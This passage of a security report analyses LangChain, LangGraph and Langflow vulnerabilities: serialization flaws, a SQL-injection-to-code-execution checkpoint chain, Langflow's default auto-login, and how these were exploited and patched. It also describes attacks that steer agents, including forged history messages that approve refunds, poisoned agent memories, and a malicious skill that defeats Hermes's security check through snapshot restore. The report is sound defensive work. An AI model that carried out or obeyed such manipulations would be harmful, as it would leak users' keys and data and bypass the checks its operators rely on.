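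The second change restricts the loader to a list of permitted classes. A new setting, `allowed_objects`, defaults to "core", which the advisory defines as objects within langchain-core. Developers can instead name individual classes or choose "all", which permits every class on LangChain's own list of loadable objects. The default should exclude ChatBedrockConverse, which belongs to a separate package, but according to the advisory's migration notes, saved objects from partner packages, such as ChatOpenAI, will load without changes. Developers who depend on either behaviour should test it.

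Third, LangChain switched `secrets_from_env` off by default. Loading a marked dictionary that names the OpenAI key no longer reads the key from the environment unless the developer turns the setting back on. This change most directly stops the theft described above, and it also covers data that an older version saved.

The last change blocks Jinja2 templates during loading. Developers who need them can remove the check, but LangChain warns against doing so for untrusted data.

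An allowed class can still do harm if an attacker chooses its arguments. LangChain's reference page *load* tells developers not to use the function on untrusted input and to treat saved data as "executable configuration rather than plain text". For example, a saved chat model can include the address of the server it connects to. If an attacker changes that address, an application that loads the model may send its customers' conversations to the attacker. Prompts from a shared library require the same caution. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026), an advisory for LangChain's LangSmith toolkit, advises organisations to review prompts as they would application code, because the toolkit cannot protect them if an attacker takes over an account inside the organisation.

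### The JavaScript version

LangChain's JavaScript library had the same weakness. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68665*, the library's `toJSON` method did not escape marked data among an object's arguments. JavaScript's standard `JSON.stringify` function calls this method automatically when converting an object to JSON text, so a developer could trigger the flaw by calling `JSON.stringify`.

The loader could again read environment variables or build objects with an attacker's arguments. It could build only classes in the import maps, the lists of available classes that the application passes to it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025), an attacker could steal secrets only if the setting `secretsFromEnv` was on. The security vendor Miggo's *CVE-2025-68665* adds that the loader used environment variables by default before the patch. GitLab gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6, which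 is lower than the Python flaw's score because it assumes no effect on integrity, while the Python score assumes a small one.

The JavaScript fixes are in @langchain/core 0.3.80 and 1.1.8, and in the main langchain package from 0.3.37 and 1.2.3. A company that uses both JavaScript and Python has to check each package separately, because version 0.3.80 of the core package is fixed in JavaScript but vulnerable in Python.

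### Why the problem returned in May 2026

The December patch gave `load` a narrow default, but some of LangChain's older functions could override it by calling `load` with the option "all". An application with the patch could therefore still let an attacker build any object on LangChain's full list. LangChain published this flaw in May 2026 as CVE-2026-44843, with a severity score of 8.2.

OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), the text of the second advisory, names three affected functions: `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, `astream_log` and version 1 of `astream_events`. All three had been on the December list. The advisory also states that an application is exposed only if all four of these conditions hold:

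1. It accepts structured input, such as JSON, from an untrusted user or network request.
2. It does not reduce that input to a fixed, harmless form before passing it to LangChain.
3. The attacker's nested dictionaries or lists survive in the inputs or outputs that LangChain records for a run.
4. It uses an affected function that later loads those records.

Suppose the shop's web chat accepts JSON and passes all of it to the agent, which keeps its history with `RunnableWithMessageHistory`. An attacker sends a marked dictionary that describes a message from the model, in which the shop has already approved a refund. LangChain turns the dictionary into a real message object and stores that object in the history. When the conversation continues, the model processes the forged message as its own earlier output. The attacker may get the refund without stealing a key or running any code. According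 to the advisory, some objects might also read credentials or contact an attacker's server when LangChain builds them.

The shop can prevent this by accepting only text in the message field. LangChain considers applications that do this unlikely to be exposed.

The same releases, langchain-core 0.3.85 and 1.3.3, fixed a bug in the December escaping. The check for secret markers had left some dictionaries of type "constructor" unescaped. LangChain also deprecated the three functions and announced that later versions will require every caller of `load` to specify which objects it may build.

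The new default did not protect functions that bypassed it, and the escaping relied on a check that also had to be correct. Both failures arise because the format distinguishes trusted objects from ordinary data only by a key that anyone can write. Narrow allowlists and strict input checks reduce the risk, but each new function that loads saved data has to apply them correctly.

### Reading files through a prompt configuration

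CVE-2026-34070, published in March 2026, is a path traversal vulnerability in LangChain's `load_prompt` and `load_prompt_from_config`. These functions build a prompt from a configuration, which may name a file containing the template or worked examples. They opened whatever file the configuration named, so an attacker could give a full path, or use `..`, which refers to the parent directory, to reach files outside the intended directory.

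LangChain's advisory *GHSA-qh6h-p6c9-ff54* (OSV, 2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5. The functions could read only `.txt` files as templates and `.json`, `.yaml` and `.yml` files as examples. This restriction is weak because Docker and Azure both store login details in JSON files.

Tokarev imagines a platform where users share prompts. An attacker uploads a customer support prompt that looks useful but takes its examples from the server's Docker settings. When someone loads it, LangChain reads the credentials from those settings into the prompt. The attacker gets them only if the application also shows the attacker the finished prompt or the model repeats its contents, a condition Tokarev omits when concluding that the attacker now has the credentials. Outsiders have no configuration to tamper with in an application that uses only prompts its own developers wrote, such as the ticket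 agent.

According to the closing advice on Tokarev's page, 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 fixes both the path traversal and the serialization flaw. But the page's timeline lists 1.2.22 as the fix for the path traversal, and LangChain's advisory confirms that version. A team that installed 1.2.5 would still be vulnerable to the path traversal.

Since version 1.2.22, the functions reject full paths and parent-folder notation unless the developer explicitly allows them. LangChain will remove the functions in version 2.0.0. CodSpeed's *fix(core): backport path-traversal fix to v0.3* shows that LangChain also merged the fix into the older 0.3 branch, but the advisory lists no fixed 0.3 release. Version 1 users need 1.3.3 or later to get the Python fixes for all three flaws. Anyone staying on 0.3 needs at least 0.3.85 and should check that their release includes the path fix.

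LangChain advised users of the old prompt functions to move to `load` and `loads`, which do not read files from disk. About six weeks later, it published the May advisory on overly broad use of `load`. The move was still sensible, but the new functions require different precautions.

### What 847 million downloads measure

Cyata and Tokarev both cite about 847 million downloads to show how far the flaws reach. Cyata took the figure from pepy.tech in late December 2025, when pypistats showed about 98 million downloads in the preceding month. If both sites counted the same thing, more than a tenth of all downloads since LangChain's release came in that month, at over three million a day, and few of those can have been new applications.

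LangChain's download total shows that the package is popular, but nobody can work out from it how many vulnerable deployments there were. The total counts every copy fetched from the package registry, including all versions since the first. A company that tests its program on a fresh machine after every change may download LangChain hundreds of times a week for a single application. Another company can download it once, build it into a server image and run that image on a thousand machines.

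An estimate would need the installed version, the features in use and the source of the data they load. Microsoft published a search that its Defender customers can run to find vulnerable versions on their own machines, but the results include applications that never use an affected flow. LangChain may also be inside a product that a company bought. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) includes a Red Hat notice that lists components of its Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI as affected.

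### Evidence of real attacks

Neither LangChain's advisories nor the accounts by Cyata, Tokarev and Microsoft report a real attack through any of the four flaws. In its assessments in MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* and *CVE-2025-68665*, dated 24 December 2025, CISA knew of demonstration code for both serialization flaws but not of active exploitation. It reached the same finding for the path traversal on 31 March 2026. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), CISA knew of neither attacks nor demonstration code for the later loading flaw on 27 May.

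CISA made each of these assessments within about a day of the CVE record's publication, so they reflect little of what happened afterwards. Cyata expected Huntr to publish exploit details automatically a few months after the December disclosure, which would have made attacks easier. A theft might also leave little evidence, because the application would save and load its data as usual. The owner might notice only when somebody used the stolen key. Microsoft suggests looking for LangChain processes that try to read sensitive environment variables or make unexpected network connections just after an exchange with the model. Many agents normally read their keys from the environment, so the unexpected connections are probably the more useful sign.

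## LangGraph saved state: from a search filter to control of the server

In June 2026 the security company Check Point published an attack on LangGraph that starts with a search of an agent's saved history and ends with commands running on the server. It combines two flaws, one in how LangGraph searched its saved data and one in how it loaded that data. Nobody confirmed that LangChain's reserved-key flaw led directly to running code on the server.

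### What a checkpointer stores

LangGraph's checkpointer saves snapshots called checkpoints, which LangGraph groups into threads. In the shop's ticket agent, each customer's conversation would be one thread. According to LangChain, an agent needs a checkpointer to remember a conversation, recover from a crash, wait for a person's approval, or go back to an earlier step for debugging. If a refund needs a manager's approval and the manager has gone home, the agent can stop and continue from the checkpoint the next morning.

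A developer can keep the checkpoints in SQLite, a small database that Tokarev describes as popular for development and local deployments. Each row holds the identifiers of the thread, the checkpoint and its parent checkpoint. It also holds the saved state as bytes, a label for their format, and metadata such as the user's name and the step number. An application can search the metadata by calling `get_state_history()` with a filter of field names and values.

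### A field name that became part of the query

Suppose the shop has a page where staff look up old conversations. Someone chooses the field `user_id` and types "alice". LangGraph turns this into a condition for the database:

```sql
WHERE json_extract(CAST(metadata AS TEXT), '$.user_id') = ?
```

The question mark stands for "alice", which LangGraph safely sends separately from the query. But LangGraph pasted the field name directly into the query. A name containing a quotation mark could end the quoted part early, and SQLite would treat the rest of the name as SQL. This SQL injection flaw is CVE-2025-67644.

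The flaw could expose private data even without the rest of the chain, because an attacker could add a condition that is true for every row. Tokarev, who reported the flaw separately, imagines a company where employees can review their own conversations with an internal assistant. An employee who tampers with the field name gets everyone's conversations, including any about personnel matters.

### A checkpoint that nobody saved

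The attacker can also make the query return a row that is not in the database. SQL's UNION operator appends the results of a second query to those of the first, and the second query can return values written directly into it rather than read from a table. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) uses this to add a false checkpoint to the search results, with a format label and a block of bytes that the attacker chooses.

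LangGraph treated the false row like any other result and passed its bytes to the loader. The attacker did not have to write to the database, so anyone who inspected the checkpoint table afterwards would not find the row.

### How loading the row ran a command

LangGraph decodes the bytes according to the row's format label. Porat chose msgpack, a compact binary format that lets developers define their own data types. LangGraph uses this feature to save Python objects for which msgpack has no type. It stores the name of a Python module, the name of something in that module, and an argument. For example, it could save a price of £34.50 as the module `decimal`, the class `Decimal` and the text "34.50". To load the price, LangGraph imports the module, finds the class and calls it with the text.

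The loader accepted any module and any name, so a forged checkpoint could specify a Python standard library function that runs operating system commands. The checkpoint could also supply the command, which LangGraph would run while still collecting the search results. This flaw, CVE-2026-28277, does not involve the language model.

An attacker who controls the server can get whatever the agent can reach. Check Point lists past conversations, customer records, the keys for the language model and access to the company's internal network. The attacker could also change how the agent treats every later customer, whereas a prompt injection may affect only one conversation.

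### Which applications were exposed

The full chain worked only if all of these conditions held:

1. The team hosted LangGraph itself and used the SQLite checkpointer.
2. The application let users search the saved history through `get_state_history()`.
3. Users could control the names of the filter fields as well as the values.
4. The installed versions contained both flaws.

If the shop's code always searches by `user_id` and takes only the value from the user, an attacker cannot tamper with the field name. LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was not affected. It runs PostgreSQL rather than SQLite, and GitHub's advisory for the SQLite flaw, *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), states that the service's customers cannot configure their own checkpointer.

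Self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, according to Check Point. If the developer doesn't require a login for the history search, anyone who can reach the server can run a search.

According to the advisory, an attacker might gain little, because users who can choose arbitrary filter fields probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. That may be true of an administrator's tool, but it does not fit Tokarev's example, in which employees should see only their own conversations. The advisory's reasoning also covers only the injection, and being able to run commands on the server gives an attacker far more power than being able to read a database.

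Neither Check Point nor Tokarev counted the applications that met these conditions. Check Point cites about 46.5 million downloads of LangGraph in a month, a figure that has the same weakness as LangChain's download total. As of 6 March 2026, CISA knew of no exploitation of the loading flaw, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026).

### The Redis checkpointer

LangGraph's JavaScript checkpointer for Redis, another database, had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-27022. GitHub's *GHSA-5MX2-W598-339M* (2026) shows that the package left both filter names and values unprotected, although Porat describes the danger as user-controlled filter names. An application with a fixed list of fields was safe from the SQLite flaw, but with Redis it could still be attacked if users typed the values.

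With the Redis flaw, an attacker could add an "or" condition that matched every thread and read other customers' conversations. The advisory describes no way to run code. Check Point's summary says the chain works with "the SQLite or Redis checkpointer", but Porat's technical account combines only the SQLite and msgpack flaws and treats the Redis flaw as a parallel issue. On the published evidence, teams using the Redis checkpointer risked leaking conversations, and only teams using SQLite risked losing control of the server through this chain.

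### The December fix and the later ones

Porat reported all three flaws to LangChain on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite flaw on 10 December, the Redis flaw on 20 February 2026 and the msgpack flaw on 5 March. The December fix blocked the attack chain by making LangGraph check the field names, so an attacker could no longer use them to inject a false row. Teams that installed it promptly were protected from this chain six months before Check Point published the details on 11 June.

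The msgpack flaw still mattered where an attacker had another way to write to the checkpoint database. In GitHub's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), LangGraph's maintainers wrote in March that they knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. That was reasonable for installations with the December fix, but in an exposed application without that fix, Porat's chain was a practical way to exploit the flaw and did not require changing any stored data.

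Check Point's summary and GitHub's advisory give langgraph 1.0.10 as the msgpack fix, but Check Point's timeline gives langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1. The loader is documented as part of LangGraph Checkpoint, so a team should check the versions of both packages. For Redis, The Hacker News (2026) lists versions before 1.0.1 as affected, but the advisory and NVD's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) give 1.0.2 as the fixed version.

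| Flaw | Package in the advisory | Fixed in | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644, SQLite search | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite | 3.0.1 | 7.3 |
| CVE-2026-27022, Redis search | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis | 1.0.2 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-28277, msgpack loading | langgraph | 1.0.10 | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-48775, JSON loading | langgraph-checkpoint | 4.1.1 | 6.8 |

The March versions are no longer enough because of the flaw in the last row, which was discovered later. PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), from a group that maintains Python's packaging tools, describes how an altered JSON checkpoint could run code when LangGraph loads it. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-48775*, the flaw also affects langgraph before 1.2.2, and the maintainers published it on 22 May. Porat wrote, in an article that appeared after that date, that LangGraph's JSON format did not lead to code execution.

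### Why the msgpack update needs a setting

By default, the loader in the March version logs a warning about any type the developer hasn't registered and then loads it anyway, so updating langgraph is not enough to block unknown objects. In *How to register type in langgraph*, a post on LangChain's user forum, sog reported such a warning with langgraph 1.1.4 and langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1. According to the warning, "a future version" would block the type.

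A developer currently has to set the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true to block unknown types. The loader then accepts a short built-in list of types, including dates and decimal numbers. When the application compiles its graph, LangGraph adds to this list the types the graph declares, along with common LangChain message classes.

Strict mode has two gaps. If a checkpointer cannot receive the list, LangGraph may log a warning and skip the check. A custom function for unpacking msgpack data can also bypass the list. The shop should test strict mode with its own checkpointer to confirm that old conversations still load and that an unregistered type does not.

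### Why the scores understate the chain

Two of the three flaws that Check Point reported could together give an attacker control of the server, although none of the three has a critical advisory score (9.0 or more). Each score rates one flaw on its own. GitHub rated the msgpack flaw at 6.8 partly because an attacker would need high privileges to write to the checkpoint database. With the SQLite flaw, the attacker could supply a false checkpoint without those privileges.

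GitHub rated the SQLite flaw as a local attack, which fits a database on a developer's laptop better than a history page on the web. It also assumed only a small effect on data integrity and none on availability. Other vulnerability databases list somewhat higher scores. vuln.today's *LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint CVE-2025-67644* (2025) reports an NVD score of 7.8 for the SQLite flaw, and PT Security's *PT-2026-23498* (2026) gives the msgpack flaw 7.2 because it assumes an attack over the network. These higher scores don't account for the chain either.

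The advisories give no combined score for the three flaws. Under CVSS 3.1, taking over the server through the history page scores 8.8 if the attacker needs an ordinary account and 9.8 if the page needs no login. A team that deals immediately only with critical flaws would have postponed all three based on their individual scores.

Fixing the highest-scoring flaws first would have been enough in this case, because the 7.3 flaw happened to be the one whose fix broke the chain. If the entry point had scored 5 and the loading flaw 7, the same policy would have left the entry point open longest. When two advisories concern the same component, a team should check whether one flaw gives an attacker what the other requires, and if so treat them as a single flaw with the combined effect.

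### Changing the record of what the agent has done

Someone who can write to the checkpoint database can cause harm without running code. Suppose the agent has refunded the customer with the broken kettle, and an attacker deletes the messages that record the refund. When the customer writes again, the conversation no longer includes the refund, so the model may request another. The attacker could instead insert a message in which a manager approves a larger refund. Strict mode would not stop this, because a forged message is an ordinary message object, which the loader is supposed to accept.

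*Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that an attacker may not even need to edit a checkpoint. It describes an attack on Hermes, an agent that takes a snapshot of its working files before changing them. The attacker supplies a skill, an add-on with instructions for the agent, that brings a malicious file into the workspace and then instructs the agent to remove the malicious part of it. Hermes saves a snapshot, makes the change, runs its security check on the clean version and records a pass. If Hermes later restores the snapshot, the malicious part comes back, but the recorded pass remains because Hermes keeps it outside the workspace.

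LangGraph applications have the same problem with anything outside the saved state. Restoring a checkpoint from before a refund does not return the money to the shop, so an agent that resumes from that point can issue the refund twice unless the developer has guarded against it.

Other attacks target long-term memory, a store of earlier records that an agent searches when it starts a new task. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the attacker repeatedly adds forged records of a completed safety check so that the agent skips the check in future. The attacker might add them through a compromised plugin, a memory store shared between users, or insider access. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker needs no access to the store and instead supplies documents with plausible examples of successful work. The agent saves these examples as experience and copies their procedures in later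 tasks without checking where they came from.

These results apply only partly to checkpoints. A forged memory works only if the agent's search retrieves it, but it can then affect many tasks. LangGraph loads a thread's checkpoint whenever that conversation resumes, so a forged checkpoint is more certain to reach the model but normally affects only that conversation.

A program can detect some tampering by computing a digest, a short value that changes when the data change, and comparing it with a digest stored where the attacker cannot reach it. *ElephantAgent* (2026) uses this method to reject edited memory files and older versions that an attacker has restored. *ContextNest* (2026) links the digests of successive versions so a forged checkpoint does not match the recorded history, but it cannot prevent tampering by someone with write permission.

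Digests don't stop MemoryGraft, because the agent itself writes the poisoned records through its normal process, so their digests are correct. Restricting who can write to the database doesn't stop it either, for the same reason. It would be safer for the shop's refund tool to check the payment provider's records before it pays, whatever the saved conversation contains.

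## Langflow: automatic login, executable components and repeated attacks

Langflow lets users write parts of a flow in Python and runs that code on its server, so a user can run commands there without exploiting any flaws, whereas Check Point's attack on LangGraph had to combine two. The login is therefore the main thing that keeps attackers out of Langflow. Until October 2026, Langflow's default settings automatically signed in anyone who opened the editor and gave them administrator access.

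### What a component can do

Langflow calls the nodes of a flow "components". A component might query a database or call a model. Web security vendor Indusface says in its bulletin *CVE-2026-0768* that a component's logic is meant to be arbitrary code that runs as part of the flow. If the shop built its order lookup in Langflow, staff could connect a database component to a model component, and if neither did quite what they needed, write a few lines of Python in a component of their own. Langflow would run that code with the permissions of its server process, which usually has the keys for the model and the order database.

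Langflow distinguishes regular users from superusers (administrators). Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai, quoted by Security Affairs, saw little point in the distinction because Langflow by design lets every regular user run code on the server.

Attempts to restrict that code have had the same problem as the filters in front of `exec`. Langflow's Python Interpreter component was supposed to offer only listed modules, by default just `math`. But IBM, which receives Langflow's vulnerability reports, explains in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* that Python's `exec` adds all the built-in functions unless the program explicitly removes them. Those functions can open files and import other modules, so the list restricted almost nothing. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component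 validation* describes a similar failure that let logged-in users bypass the restrictions on custom components.

### How automatic login worked

The setting `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` lets someone try Langflow on a laptop without first choosing a password. According to a comment in Langflow's code, the setting bypasses authentication and should be used only in development. But it was on by default, so a team that put Langflow on a public server without changing it gave every visitor administrator access to the editor.

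An earlier edition of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* said that requests from other programs needed an API key even with automatic login on. This gave little protection because, according to IBM, anyone who could reach the server could request a superuser token without a password. The token proves to the server that the sender has logged in, and the editor got its session from the address that issued it. IBM numbered the flaw CVE-2026-9103 and reported that the token remained valid for 365 days.

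A firewall did not fully protect a Langflow server either, because Langflow's default settings let any website send requests to it through a visitor's browser and read the replies. If an employee of the shop opened a malicious page, the page could request a token from the Langflow server on the office network and send it to the attacker.

### CVE-2025-3248: a login in front of the code validator

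When a user writes a component, Langflow checks the code before adding it to the flow. The editor sends the code to an endpoint (an address where a server accepts one kind of request), and the server runs it with `exec` during the check. Horizon3.ai found that the endpoint ran anyone's code without requiring a login or using a sandbox, and reported the flaw in February 2025. According to Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025), most Langflow servers on the internet had authentication enabled, but the endpoint did not check for it.

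Langflow 1.3.0, released in late March 2025, required users to log in before calling the endpoint. This blocked strangers on any server with a working login, but the endpoint still ran any code a logged-in user sent. On a server with automatic login, a stranger could get a superuser token and then send the code.

IBM (2026) published this combination as CVE-2026-9198 on 2 July 2026, about fifteen months after the first fix. It affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, has a severity score of 9.8 and works on a default installation. *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026), a government alert from CSA Singapore, confirms that attackers were using it by early August. IBM told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1, but later versions still had automatic login on by default.

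A Langflow server could still accept a publicly known password after an administrator switched from automatic login to password login. With automatic login on, Langflow created a superuser account with "langflow" as both the username and the password. It was supposed to remove this account when an administrator turned automatic login off, but *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, an advisory from Horizon3.ai, shows that versions up to 1.10.1 kept the account if anyone had already used automatic login.

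Many owners never installed even the first fix. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, July 2026) describes attackers who used CVE-2025-3248 to install a program that floods other computers with traffic. They wanted the server's network connection and had no particular interest in the language model or its keys.

### CVE-2026-33017: public flows that accepted a caller's code

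Langflow lets users publish a flow so that people without an account can run it from a link. If the shop published an assistant for questions about kettles, a visitor's browser would send the flow's identifier and the question, and the server would load the stored flow and run it. The endpoint also accepted an optional `data` field, which could hold a complete flow definition. If the caller filled it in, the server ignored the stored flow and built the caller's version, including any Python inside it.

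Aviral Srivastava reported the flaw on 26 February 2026. He explained in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) that Langflow could not reuse its earlier fix of requiring a login, because this endpoint is meant to be open to anyone and a login would break public flows. He proposed removing the `data` field so that visitors could run only what the owner had saved.

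The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 and affects versions up to 1.8.1. When attacks began in March, the fix was in a development version, 1.9.0.dev8, which many companies would hesitate to install on a production server. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) advised anyone without a patched version to block the endpoint or turn off public flows.

The repair may also have been incomplete. *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes callers supplying Python through the same endpoint in versions before 1.9.2. The two records may partly describe the same flaw, but fixing both requires at least version 1.9.2. Even then, the endpoint passed a caller's `files` field to Langflow's storage without checking it, as IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* reported in August.

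### What Sysdig's decoys recorded

Langflow's advisory for CVE-2026-33017 appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Within hours, the cloud security company Sysdig set up vulnerable Langflow servers as honeypots across several cloud providers and regions. The first attack arrived at 16:04 UTC on 18 March, about 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig found no public demonstration code at that time and concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable endpoint and explained how attackers could inject code.

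The earliest attacks came from four IP addresses and all used the same short program. It ran a harmless command that prints the current user's name and sent the output to an outside server, so the attacker could see that the exploit had worked. The requests carried the name of Nuclei, a tool that tests many servers for known flaws. Nuclei's public collection had no test for this flaw yet, so somebody had probably written a private one.

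Other attackers used their own scripts. One listed the server's folders, read its file of user accounts and tried to download a second program from a server prepared in advance. At 20:55, just before the 25th hour, an attacker copied the server's environment variables, where Langflow deployments typically keep database logins and keys for model providers. The attacker then searched for database and configuration files and read the stored secrets.

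Sysdig counted six source addresses in 48 hours, but only two operators may have used them. Sysdig thinks one operator probably used all four scanning addresses. The other two addresses sent stolen data to the same server, so a single operator probably used them too, although two groups could have shared a toolkit.

A honeypot is good evidence of what attackers do and that they had started by a certain date. It cannot rule out earlier attacks on real servers, particularly since Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory. It also cannot show how many companies lost data. Sysdig writes that the stolen keys gave access to connected databases, but all the attacks it describes took place on its own decoys.

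Sysdig does not say whether its decoys used automatic login, so the study also does not show how much that setting mattered. The scanners created a flow and then attacked through it. The attack would probably have failed on a server that required a login, unless the attacker knew the identifier of a flow the owner had already published.

The internet-scanning company Censys found about 470 Langflow servers on the public internet in May 2025, though the number may have grown by March 2026. Sysdig infers a large number of exposed servers from Langflow's more than 145,000 GitHub stars, but stars, like downloads, are not a measure of running servers.

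### CVE-2026-0768: eight months from disclosure to a wave of attacks

CVE-2026-0768 is also a flaw in the component validator. Paganini (2026), in *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*, gives it a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions up to 1.4.2 as affected. An attacker needs no account, even though Langflow added a login requirement to the validator in version 1.3.0. Automatic login is one possible explanation.

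A researcher reported the flaw in July 2025 through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes findings to software makers. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw became public in January 2026 as a zero-day, with no official fix available. Attackers showed little interest until late August, when isolated probes turned into continuous scanning within days. The security company VulnCheck recorded more than 360 attempts, mostly from Russia, on its decoys in the UK. The attackers looked for environment variables, secret keys and remote-login access.

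It is unclear what the fix closed. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* recommends version 1.12.0 or later, but warns that the vendor has not confirmed that the flaw is closed. Version 1.12.0 adds an optional sandbox for components that run code, which could help even if an attacker gets past the login, but administrators have to turn it on. That version is also vulnerable to the flaws IBM published in October.

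### How much time owners have

The interval between disclosure and attack varied from less than a day to several months. Attacks on CVE-2026-33017 began 20 hours after disclosure. Probes for CVE-2025-3248 began reaching the SANS Internet Storm Center's honeypots two days after researchers published working attack code in April 2025, and about two weeks after the fix. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists 9 January 2026 as the publication date of CVE-2026-0768 and 29 August as the date of its first confirmed exploitation.

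An owner cannot tell in advance which of these intervals to expect. Sysdig cites a median of about 20 days for organisations to install patches. A company that took that long would have left CVE-2026-33017 unpatched for 19 days after the first attack on the decoys. It would have patched CVE-2026-0768 in time if the vendor had offered a confirmed fix in January.

Sysdig also cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 vulnerabilities. It puts the median time to exploitation at 771 days in 2018 and only hours in 2024. Langflow's record only partly matches the 2024 figure. CVE-2026-33017 was unusually easy to exploit because the advisory described the method and a single request could be enough. Attackers have less reason to hurry when a flaw requires a stolen password or a rare setting.

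### Which Langflow flaws are in the KEV catalogue

CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed six Langflow flaws as of its update of 30 October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Separate notices account for all six:

| Flaw | Weakness | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code validator ran code without a login | May 2025 |
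| CVE-2026-33017 | Public-flow endpoint ran a caller's code | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow did not properly check which website a request came from | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Users could run other users' flows | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Langflow loaded functions from an untrusted source | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login combined with the code validator | 4 August 2026 |

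Holm Security counted only five entries in the catalogue as of 1 September, although all six had been listed by then. The dates for the less familiar entries come from The Hacker News (CVE-2025-34291), Premiere PC's *CVE-2026-0770* (CVE-2026-0770) and the security company Field Effect (CVE-2026-9198). Cal-CSIC's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identifed in LangFlow*, a Californian state advisory, confirms that CVE-2026-0770 is in the catalogue.

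CVE-2026-0768 is missing from CISA's catalogue despite VulnCheck's evidence. In late November, the threat tracker OffSeq still listed it as absent from the catalogue and had no record of exploitation. A team that patched only what CISA lists would have left the flaw unpatched while attackers tried to exploit it hundreds of times.

CVE-2026-55255 let a logged-in user run somebody else's flow by sending its identifier, because Langflow did not check who owned the flow. It is the only entry in the table that does not let an attacker run their own code. In June, Sysdig watched one operator use this flaw and CVE-2026-33017 against the same server. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that the operator ran the hijacked flows with a prompt to "leak api keys".

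CVE-2026-55255 matters more to a hosting service that keeps each customer's code in a separate sandbox than to a company running its own server. An attacker who can run code in one sandbox cannot necessarily reach the others, but can use this flaw to make the service run a victim's flow with the victim's credentials. On a company's own server, the flaw adds nothing for an attacker who can already run code. Help Net Security gives 1.9.2 as the fixed version, while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) lists only versions before 1.9.1 as affected, so 1.9.2 is the safer choice.

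There is little evidence of ransomware. GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry for CVE-2026-33017 lists ransomware use as "Unknown", which means that CISA had not linked the flaw to a ransomware campaign, though this does not rule one out. Sysdig judged that the operator it saw in June, who harvested keys and tried to install further software, was opportunistic and after money.

### The MCP endpoint as another way in

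Langflow can offer its flows as tools to other applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the shop offered its order lookup this way, an outside assistant could call it, and the lookup would run with the database login stored in the flow. The MCP endpoint therefore needs the same protection as the editor, but Langflow used separate code to check MCP callers, and that code failed repeatedly.

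Langflow versions up to 1.9.6 let unauthorized users reach protected projects and carry out MCP operations. IBM published this flaw as CVE-2026-7663 and fixed it in 1.10.0. According to IBM's August bulletin, MCP projects also had a default login type of "none", for which Langflow did not require an API key. When MCP Composer, an optional part of Langflow, was on, the server treated a caller with no credentials as the superuser. IBM said an earlier fix had been incomplete. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* also reports weak checks on the commands that Langflow uses to start MCP servers, a problem it shares with Flowise.

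On 28 October 2026, IBM published four more flaws, which affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8:

| Flaw | Severity | Account needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Bypassing authentication |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Running code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with low privileges | Making Langflow's built-in assistant produce a component that runs system commands |
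| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Reading poorly protected credentials |

A public module for Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack programs, targets CVE-2026-93680 and shows how the MCP endpoint and automatic login work together. The module connects to the endpoint without credentials, starts a session and lists the available tools. Its author tested it on Langflow 1.8.4 with automatic login on. The module does not run code, but an attacker can learn from the list which flows handle refunds or customer records.

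According to IBM, one of the four flaws lets an attacker execute code by listing MCP tools, and another is an incomplete fix to an automatic-login control. The Hacker News does not match the incomplete fix to a CVE number, but KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), a German security article, identifies it as one of the two critical flaws. Neither article explains how listing tools leads to code execution. The Hacker News reports that the bulletin does not say whether turning off automatic login protects a vulnerable server, so owners should update rather than rely on that setting.

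The module's author lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, a narrower range than IBM's. IBM's range is safer to follow, because another method may work on version 1.12 even if this module does not.

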